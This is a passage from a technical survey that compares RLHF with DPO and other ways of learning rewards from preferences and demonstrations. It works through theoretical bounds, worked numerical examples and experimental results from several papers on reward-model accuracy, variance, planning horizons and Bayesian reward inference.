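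| Method and comparisons | A | B | C | Plain value | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF, any mix of comparisons | 66% | 9% | 25% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| DPO, almost only A with C | 87% | 2% | 12% | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| DPO, almost only B with C | 9% | 67% | 24% | −0.15 | −0.42 |

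In the last row, nearly all the data show that B is better than C. The policy can express this only by raising B's probability and lowering A's, so it favours the second-best response and earns less reward than the reference policy. The raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reference policy produced each response a third of the time, so neither a wrong behavioural model nor poor coverage caused the failure. RLHF avoids it here because its reward model can express all three rewards, and the policy's limits matter only in the second stage, which optimises value.

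The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives DPO some of the same freedom. It adds a correction to each response's implicit reward, but allows only corrections that would not change the best policy in the class. Near the uniform reference, raising t moves probability from B to A and leaves C's unchanged. The best t therefore stays the same if we add equal amounts to the rewards of A and B, or any amount to the reward of C. With these corrections, the model can match all the true reward gaps at t = 1/(2β), regardless of which pairs raters compare most.

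The argument is local. It holds when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives t = 0.050, and the best t is 0.053. With β = 1, it gives t = 0.5 when the best t is 0.995, and its regularised value of 0.12 is only slightly above what DPO gets from equal comparisons. It still avoids the severe failure in the last row of the table.

The repair is also difficult to apply to a language model. AuxDPO fits two corrections for every comparison and requires them, on average, to have no effect on the policy's gradient. A network usually has far more parameters than the data has responses, so generally only corrections of zero meet this requirement exactly, and they would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict requirement, so the strength of the penalty matters.

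Their results are still encouraging. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When the training data came from the same set of questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, so these tests do not show whether AuxDPO does as well as two-stage RLHF.

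### When no reward fits the comparisons

A richer policy class would solve the problem in the last example, but it does not help if no reward fits the raters' choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

Let f(A, B) be the log-odds that raters prefer A to B. Under Bradley-Terry this is a difference of two rewards, so going round any three responses the differences cancel:

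f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

Wills and colleagues call the left side the curl. They define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl over randomly drawn triples, and prove that it is zero exactly when some reward fits all the choice probabilities.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73.1% of the time. This ranking is consistent, but the log-odds are all 1, so the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two win rates would imply that A beats C 88.1% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A beats B 66.5% of the time and C 79.7%.

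More data or a bigger network cannot remove this error. If the class is rich enough, the remaining excess risk, meaning the population loss above the lowest any predictor can achieve, is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. Wills and colleagues also show that the excess risk is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl when all the real and predicted probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, with the pairs drawn at random from the three responses, the triangle-curl is 0.22 and the excess risk is 0.0074, which lies between the lower bound of about 0.0015 and the upper bound of 0.0093.

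The policy is only slightly worse in this case, because the best fit still ranks A first and C last. If C beat A 73.1% of the time instead, the preferences would form a cycle. The best fit would then give all three responses the same score, and DPO would leave the reference policy unchanged.

The same limit applies to RLHF when its reward model uses Bradley-Terry, so it gives no reason to prefer either method, but it is part of what DPO can lose. For a network of limited depth and width, Wills and colleagues bound the excess risk after n comparisons by the sum of a term for the network's limited capacity, the triangle-curl term, and two terms for sampling error. One of the sampling terms falls as 1/√n, and the other grows with the network's complexity. The capacity term can shrink very slowly as the network grows. If a prompt and response together take 1,000 numbers to describe, doubling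 both depth and width reduces it by about half a percent, even for the smoothest rewards the theorem covers.

They then use excess risk to bound the policy's contextual preference accuracy, the share of choices in which training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. This accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess risk. In the example with consistent rankings, that bound is 12 percentage points, while the real shortfall is zero. A policy can score high on this measure and still give bad responses. If the reference policy gives a bad response 100 times as often as a good one and training reduces the ratio to 50, that counts as a success. Both responses may even have become less likely, while responses that nobody compared have become more likely.

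### How much data each method needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods by the number of parameters each has to learn. They assume a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. Excluding the regret added by using a soft policy, regret is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Making β tiny would reduce the added regret, but in DPO it would also increase the sampling error. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which gives regret of the same order. With 100,000 comparisons, 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, and ignoring constants, these rates give a regret of 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

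For a fixed β, these bounds suggest that DPO does better with enough data, since its sampling error falls as 1/n. But if both methods use the same features and β, they give the same policy, so the difference in rates must come from how the bounds were proved. The comparison of dimensions is more informative. Nika and colleagues expect the difference in dimension to matter most in tasks with several steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

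They also consider a linear reward model that is wrong by up to ε for some responses. RLHF's bound then includes an extra 2ε that more data can't remove. DPO's extra term can shrink along with β if the policy class contains the optimum. This agrees with the case where Shi and colleagues find an advantage for DPO.

Shi and colleagues show that RLHF can need less data even when the reward model and the language model have the same number of parameters. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the right probability for that token depends on what is likely to follow.

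Suppose a response has two tokens and gets a reward of 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy produces a good second token 90% of the time after the first token X, and 10% of the time after Y. With β = 1, the ratio of X's probability to Y's is 2.2 times as high under the optimal policy as under the reference, although neither X nor Y affects the reward directly. A reward model only has to learn which second tokens are good. DPO must also learn from the comparisons which first tokens tend to lead to them. RLHF's policy eventually has to encode the same information, but it can learn this from the reward model and its own samples, without more comparisons from raters.

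This can hide a simple structure in the reward. In the paper's construction, the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, but the future value, which depends on how the reference policy continues, can involve all of them. With n comparisons, a reward learner that knows the reward is sparse can reduce the average squared error in reward gaps to order (k log d)/n. No estimator for the DPO model can do better than order d/n once n is at least about d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so the reward learner needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons for the same accuracy, ignoring constants.

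The theorem covers only two-token responses and treats the second token's weights as known. If the features describe whole responses instead of tokens, the methods do not differ. The estimator that achieves k log d/n must find the best set of k features, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, has a guarantee of only √(k log d/n). With a million comparisons, that is 0.008, compared with 0.00007 for the impractical estimator and 0.001 for DPO. The lower bound for DPO does not apply to much smaller datasets, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for the practical estimator, although that estimator may do better than its guarantee.

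The result for regularised regret is even weaker. The upper bound for RLHF is of order √(dk log d/n), and the lower bound for DPO is of order d²/n. With a million comparisons, the bounds are 0.26 and 1. DPO's bound falls faster, so the two cross at around 14 million comparisons. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer shows that RLHF is better.

To test the prediction, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large both as a reward model and with DPO, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They used separate labels for which response was better and which was safer, and repeated each run with three random seeds. For both kinds of label, the explicit reward model ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This fits the theory, but they did not measure whether the reward was sparse or whether future value made DPO less accurate. They acknowledge that limited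 computing power kept their models small.

### Why two stages often win in practice

Larger comparisons also tend to favour RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* compares RLHF with DPO on a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. The RLHF model won 42% of the comparisons, the DPO model won 30%, and the rest were ties.

Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling because the reward model usually starts from the same network as the policy and learns from the same comparisons. Training a reward model on the data can lose information but cannot add any, and sampling new responses for that model to score cannot add any either.

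They first checked that the advantage was real by training two policies to summarise online posts. They trained the first with DPO on human comparisons. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries for each post, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new comparison. They then trained the second policy on these new comparisons with DPO's loss and the same settings, so the two policies differed only in their training data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

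Several simple explanations did not fit the results. The two policies had the same kind of regularisation and took the same number of training steps. If extra samples merely made optimisation easier, adding more should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. The reward model also did not depend on unusually varied data, because it could still improve a DPO policy when all the training summaries came from a single model.

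Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Even neural networks large enough to represent complicated functions seem to learn simple ones from fewer examples. The first stage therefore tends to find a simple reward, and the second stage searches only the policies that are optimal for it. DPO has to search all policies, including many that no simple reward would produce. The earlier maze example relied on the same idea, and Shi and colleagues' sparse reward is a worked example of it.

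Swamy and colleagues tested this on tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the second stage improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also tried a reward that counts how many words match a reference summary in the same order. A model can judge by this standard only if it knows the reference summary, in which case it could write it. Here the second stage gave no improvement. The first result is weak evidence, because a two-word summary leaves little room for improvement. The second is stronger, because further ordinary DPO training did raise the score slightly, so there was still room to improve. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which supports their case.

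If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy everywhere. In their experiment, the advantage stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the advantage to disappear, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can judge responses accurately even if it cannot write good ones. This challenges one part of this account, that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the model must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin m, the model may only have to make correct responses exp(m/β) times as likely. With m = 1 and β = 0.1, that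 factor is about 22,000, which would raise a probability of one in a trillion to only one in 45 million.

They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model with an implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The implicit-reward model never produced a correct route, so it was useless as a policy, but an exact second stage with the same reward and the same β would have returned the same policy.

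Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards depend too much on a response's exact words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is often similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of individual tokens. Training that raises the reward of one answer can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it, because making one answer's tokens more likely can make the paraphrase's tokens less likely at the same points in the text.

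In a controlled test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to rank four answers that expressed agreement above four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

This explains why an implicit reward can be less accurate than an explicit one, but Swamy and colleagues were comparing policies, so both explanations may be partly right. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on varied preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model also ranked below explicit reward models of similar size, although they had different training data. Implicit rewards seem to have more trouble with new wording than with new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained models on general conversation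 and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit rewards were at least as accurate as the explicit ones.

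## Can a learner with limited data gain by optimising a different objective?

RLHF and DPO both treat a fitted reward, explicit or implicit, as if it were true. When data are limited, there may be better ways to use the fitted reward.

A learner with limited data can sometimes beat the plug-in policy by optimising a different objective. It can be pessimistic, plan less far ahead, average over the rewards that might be true or, if its optimiser is weak, use a reward that is easier to learn from. As shown earlier, no objective leads to a higher value than planning exactly with the true reward, but a learner with limited data does not have θ*, so the plug-in policy is the more useful comparison.

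### Planning less far ahead

Suppose going left earns 1 immediately and nothing more. Going right earns nothing immediately, then a reward at each of the next 20 steps. The learner's estimate of the reward for going left is exact, but its estimate of each later reward has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The true discount is 0.99. The table gives the expected regret when the learner plans with different discounts.

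| Discount used for planning | Later rewards are really 0 | Later rewards are really 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

With the true discount, the combined error has a standard deviation of 4.0, and the choice is nearly random. A discount of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.58 by giving very little weight to rewards after the first few steps. This helps if those later rewards are worthless, but otherwise it hurts.

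Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to learning from demonstrations. Their expert acts optimally for a reward between 0 and R with discount γ₀. The learner fits a reward using a discount γ̂ of its own choice, then plans with the same γ̂. Let H₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀) be the expert's horizon and h = 1/(1 − γ̂) the learner's, which they call the effective horizon. For N demonstrated state-action pairs and S states, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ

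Regret ≤ 2Rh² √(log(S|Π|/(2δ)) / (2N)) + R(H₀ − h).

Here |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward when the discount is γ̂. The first term bounds the error from fitting a reward to limited data, and it grows with the learner's horizon. The second is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which disappears when γ̂ = γ₀. An intermediate horizon can therefore give the lowest bound. With more data, a longer horizon works better, much as a smaller β does.

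Xu and colleagues tested this in four kinds of grid world with a true discount of 0.99. In two, the agent looked for a few goal squares, and in the other two the reward depended on coloured objects. They fitted rewards by linear programming with various discounts and counted the states in which the learned policy disagreed with the expert. In every task, and for every amount of data, the discount with the fewest disagreements was below 0.99.

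They also chose the discount by cross-validation, fitting rewards to 80% of the demonstrations and testing the resulting policies on the rest. This did almost as well as choosing it by using the expert's action in every state. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave similar results when the true horizon was 20 steps.

### Does the horizon explain the improvement?

These experiments are good evidence that a shorter horizon can help a learner match an expert. The theoretical explanation is much weaker.

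The discount that minimises an upper bound on regret need not minimise the regret itself. If the square root in the bound is treated as a constant κ, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4κ), where it equals R(H₀ − h/2). Whenever this h is shorter than the expert's horizon, the bound is still more than half of the largest possible regret. For example, take 100 states, R = 1, γ₀ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and only one policy in the class. After 1,000 demonstrated pairs, the bound is lowest at γ̂ = 0.76, where it is 98 out of a possible 100. The analysis assumes a deterministic expert and demonstrations from states drawn uniformly at random, so after 1,000 pairs there is a 99.6% chance that the learner has seen the expert act in every state. It could then copy the expert and have no regret.

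The proof also has a gap. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent data points is likely to stray from its average, based on how much one point can change it. In the proof, each demonstrated pair can change the error by up to R/(1 − γ̂). With that limit, the inequality gives a margin that grows as √N, as the paper's appendix shows, but the theorem's margin shrinks as 1/√N. According to the appendix, large errors still become less likely, but for a fixed probability of failure the margin it derives grows with N.

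The claim about the number of policies depends on an unusually strong assumption. Xu and colleagues state that only one policy is optimal at γ̂ = 0, and that the number rises steeply as γ̂ approaches 1. They require each reward to have a single best immediate action in every state. But any deterministic policy is optimal at γ̂ = 0 if the reward is 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others. With 100 states and 9 actions, that makes 9¹⁰⁰ policies instead of one. Xu and colleagues also prove that a policy that can be optimal at one discount can be optimal at any higher one, so the number would be the same at every discount.

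Their claim holds if all the allowed rewards share the same best immediate action in each state. The learner would then know those actions before seeing any data, which in a one-step problem would mean knowing the best policy.

The claim makes more sense for planning with a known reward and estimated dynamics, which Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied in 2015. At a discount of zero, the known reward determines the policy whatever the dynamics are. Xu and colleagues study the opposite case, where the dynamics are known and the reward is unknown.

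Their linear-programming experiments learn a reward that depends only on the state, but this does not rescue the count. For any function V, the reward

r(s) = V(s) − γ̂ maxₐ E[V(s′) | s, a]

makes V the optimal value function. The policies that can be optimal are therefore the same for every γ̂ above zero. The horizon could still matter because the method limits the size of the reward and requires the expert's actions to be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, which rules out more policies when the horizon is short. The theorem does not analyse this effect.

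Some details of the experiments also complicate the explanation. In the linear-programming tests, the best discount started high when data were very scarce, fell sharply as data increased, then slowly rose, but the bound predicts only the rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with very few demonstrations needs a long horizon to extrapolate to unseen states. In the maximum-entropy tests, they collected new demonstrations for each horizon but kept the total number of demonstrated states constant. A learner with a horizon of 5 therefore saw four times as many random starting points as one with a horizon of 20, which may have helped it.

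Their measure of success was also agreement with the expert, not value. If two routes to a goal are equally short, taking the one the expert didn't take counts as an error at each state where the actions differ, but loses no value. An action that leaves the agent unable to reach the goal counts as one error and can lose almost all the value.

Cross-validation does not depend on the theory, so it is a reasonable way to choose a discount when the goal is to imitate the expert in the same environment. The learned reward should then be used with that same discount. Skalse and Abate's detour example showed that a reward that fits the demonstrations can lead to bad choices if the discount is corrected later.

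### Averaging over possible rewards

A shorter horizon reduces the influence of distant rewards even if the learner knows them precisely. A Bayesian learner instead gives less weight to whatever the data leave uncertain. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines a prior belief about the reward with evidence from an expert's actions to produce a posterior, a probability distribution over rewards given the data.

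If the dynamics are known, the learner can find the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior by planning with a single reward. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. This number does not depend on the reward, and the value of π under a reward r is Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a). Averaging over the posterior gives

E[V_r(π) | data] = Σ d_π(s, a) E[r(s, a) | data].

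The right side is the value of π under the posterior mean reward, so the optimal policy for that reward is the best policy given the data. This also holds with an entropy bonus or KL penalty, because neither depends on the reward.

The posterior mean can lead to a different choice from the most likely reward. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −5 otherwise, and a safe option is worth 0. A learner that plans with the most likely reward takes the action. But the action's mean reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the learner should choose the safe option. The mean is never the action's true value, but it leads to the better decision on average.

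In the left-right example, suppose the later rewards are equally likely to be all 0 or all 0.1. A learner that plans with the true discount and the posterior mean has an average regret of 0.36, compared with 0.37 for the plug-in policy at the true discount, 0.37 for a discount of 0.9 and 0.40 for 0.5. The gain is small because the data are so noisy, but no other rule based on the same data has a lower average regret under this prior.

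A learner that could compute the posterior mean exactly, and cared only about expected reward, would gain nothing from a shorter horizon or a KL penalty. Those methods can help a learner that lacks a good prior or cannot compute the posterior mean. The ideal proxy in Aouad and colleagues' scaling law was also a posterior mean, so optimising it harder never reduced the expected true reward.

One limit of the result is that it requires known dynamics. Suppose a robot can earn 3 by going through a door and coming back, or 1 by staying. The door either always works or never works, with equal probability, so the trip is worth 1.5 on average. A planner that uses the average dynamics assumes an independent 50% chance each way, so it values the trip at 0.75 and stays.

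The scale of the reward can also be a problem. If β is unknown, the learner cannot infer the scale from a softmax expert's demonstrations, because multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The larger reward still counts ten times as much in the mean. More generally, anything the data cannot determine depends on the prior, even with unlimited data.

Finally, the result assumes that the learner must act without finding out more. In the example with +1 and −5, a learner that first asked what the action was worth could take it only when it was worth +1, earning 0.7 on average. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.7 of reward to ask.

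### When the designer forgot about lava

People sometimes write a reward function by hand, and this is also evidence about what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as an observation that the learner should interpret in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They call the written reward a proxy. Their model of the designer is

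P(proxy | r*) ∝ exp(k × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

where k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The learner inverts this model to get a posterior over r*.

In one example, Alice writes a proxy reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly by crossing dirt and avoid grass where possible. She never considers lava. Since the training environment contains no lava, a reward that heavily penalises it would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Her proxy therefore provides no information about the reward for lava, so the posterior for that part of the reward is the same as the prior.

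The posterior mean may not protect the robot. Suppose crossing lava avoids a detour that would reduce the reward by 2, and the prior makes rewards of +10 and −10 for lava equally likely. The mean is 0, so a robot that plans with it crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the mean discards the uncertainty they wanted the robot to take into account. They instead draw a set of possible rewards from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case value across that set, which in this example is the detour.

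The training maps had no lava, and the test maps had 5% lava. The robot that took the proxy literally often crossed the lava, while the robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning usually avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about lava. Both robots did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design had a harder task because the labels are a non-linear function of the robot's observations. It had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned from those labels and estimate how uncertain that reward was. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the posterior and how much from worst-case planning, because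 no robot in the main experiment planned with the posterior mean.

Worst-case planning has a technical difficulty that planning with the mean does not. Adding the same amount to every option's reward does not change which option has the highest mean, but it can change which has the best worst case if the amount differs between possible reward functions. For example, suppose the added amounts make the second of two options always worth 0. A worst-case planner then chooses the second unless the first is better under every possible reward function. If the amounts make the first always worth 0 instead, the planner favours the first.

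Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. They tried three, and the best was the robot's average behaviour in training. They suspect the right choice depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method for learning from comparisons needs a reference vector for the same reason.

Like other pessimistic learners, a worst-case planner misses good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

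A different prior could also make the robot cautious. If the prior gives lava a 75% chance of being worth −10 and a 25% chance of being worth +10, the mean is −5 and the robot takes the detour. Someone who thinks unfamiliar things are more often harmful than helpful can put that belief into the prior and still plan with the mean. Worst-case planning is more useful when nobody can specify such a prior, or when a disaster matters more than its effect on the mean reflects.

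### Rewards for a limited optimiser

Even when the true reward is known, a different reward can help because the agent may be unable to optimise the true one well. Suppose a robot in a corridor looks only two steps ahead, and the only reward is a prize of 10 five steps to the right. The robot finds no reward for any action, so it wanders. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the prize and −1 for each step away, the robot goes straight there. A robot that could look five steps ahead would find the prize without the added reward.

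Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general framework for this problem. A designer has a measure of success, called fitness, and a distribution of environments. The optimal reward is the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness:

r° = argmax over r of E[fitness of the agent when it learns from r].

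If the designer can choose fitness itself as the reward, the optimal reward never does worse than fitness. It does no better if the agent already maximises fitness perfectly, but for a limited agent the best reward may be quite different from fitness. The original work used an evolutionary setting, in which natural selection favours animals whose rewards lead to reproductive success across many environments.

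*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a two-level algorithm. The inner level trains a policy on a mixture of the true reward and a designer's hints, and the outer level adjusts the mixture based on how much true reward the trained policy receives. If the hints are misleading, the outer level can reduce their weight to zero. It also adjusts the discount factor and favours a small one, because a policy can do well with a small discount factor only if the reward gives useful feedback quickly.

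The optimiser determines which reward changes help. The extra reward in the corridor is a form of potential shaping, and it helped because the robot could not look far enough ahead. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged but can make estimates of it noisier. A policy gradient learner may therefore need a reward that is not equivalent to the true one. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops methods that adapt the reward to the learner's current policy during training.

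The designer can choose a reward in this way only if they can measure true success. A developer who has only a learned reward can still use the method to optimise it more effectively, but a better optimiser will also find more of that reward's errors.

### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

In RLHF, developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be very slow.

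The reason is easiest to see for a softmax policy with a separate adjustable score for each response y. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient changes that score at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π).

If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, all these rates are close to zero. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them.

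Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order variance^(−1/3). Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, and a highly inaccurate one with which training improves it much faster. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good response and much lower rewards to all the others, which it ranks almost entirely in the wrong order.

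To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They put all the rewards on a common scale because multiplying a reward by ten increases its variance a hundredfold. The table shows four of the seven rewards they used.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
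| Same ranking as the true reward, with smaller gaps | 100% | 0.111 |
| Model trained on the policy's own responses | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Model trained on responses from an existing dataset | 58.7% | 0.314 |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For about the first two passes through the training prompts, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and the true reward could start to fall.

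After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with that gain, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance, so the exact values may not hold in other cases.

A reward model that is good for one policy can be poor for another, because the variance of its rewards depends on which responses the policy gives. In a second experiment, the best of four public reward models differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true reward.

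The problem comes from the optimiser. In best-of-n sampling, which uses no gradient, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Natural policy gradient would also avoid the problem in theory, but Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter.

*ReDit* (2025) proposes adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values, to increase their variance. But noise that averages zero and does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the theorem about variance does not explain why this would speed up training.

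### Errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre response even when the gaps between rewards are large, and that a reward model can prevent this by underrating that response.

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 79 bad ones have −1. The policy starts by giving the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time and each bad one 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre response's score initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, while the best response's score rises at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The probability of the best response therefore falls at first, even though training uses the true reward. Once the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes. If a reward model wrongly gives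 the mediocre response −1, the probability of the best response rises from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Let p be its initial probability. Training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) time to escape the mediocre response, while training on the altered reward takes at most on the order of 1/p. Ignoring constants, the ratio of these bounds is only 2.9 when p is one in a million, so the guaranteed advantage grows slowly as p shrinks. The theorem also treats the responses as unrelated. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to give it may not delay learning the best one.

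Other errors, such as a wrong reward for a response that the policy almost never gives, have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. The greedy policy in the earlier examples chose a rare, overrated response because it searches all the responses, whereas gradient training takes a long time to reach a rare one.

The theory is relevant to whether a reward should give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two instructions in the same response, where one instruction might be to start with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each instruction sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing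 reward failed, so initial difficulty alone does not determine which reward works better.

To help developers choose better reward models, they also revised the accuracy measure to ignore a ranking mistake if the worse response still gets less than the policy's average reward, since training is then unlikely to favour it. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using a separate reward model as the true reward. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.
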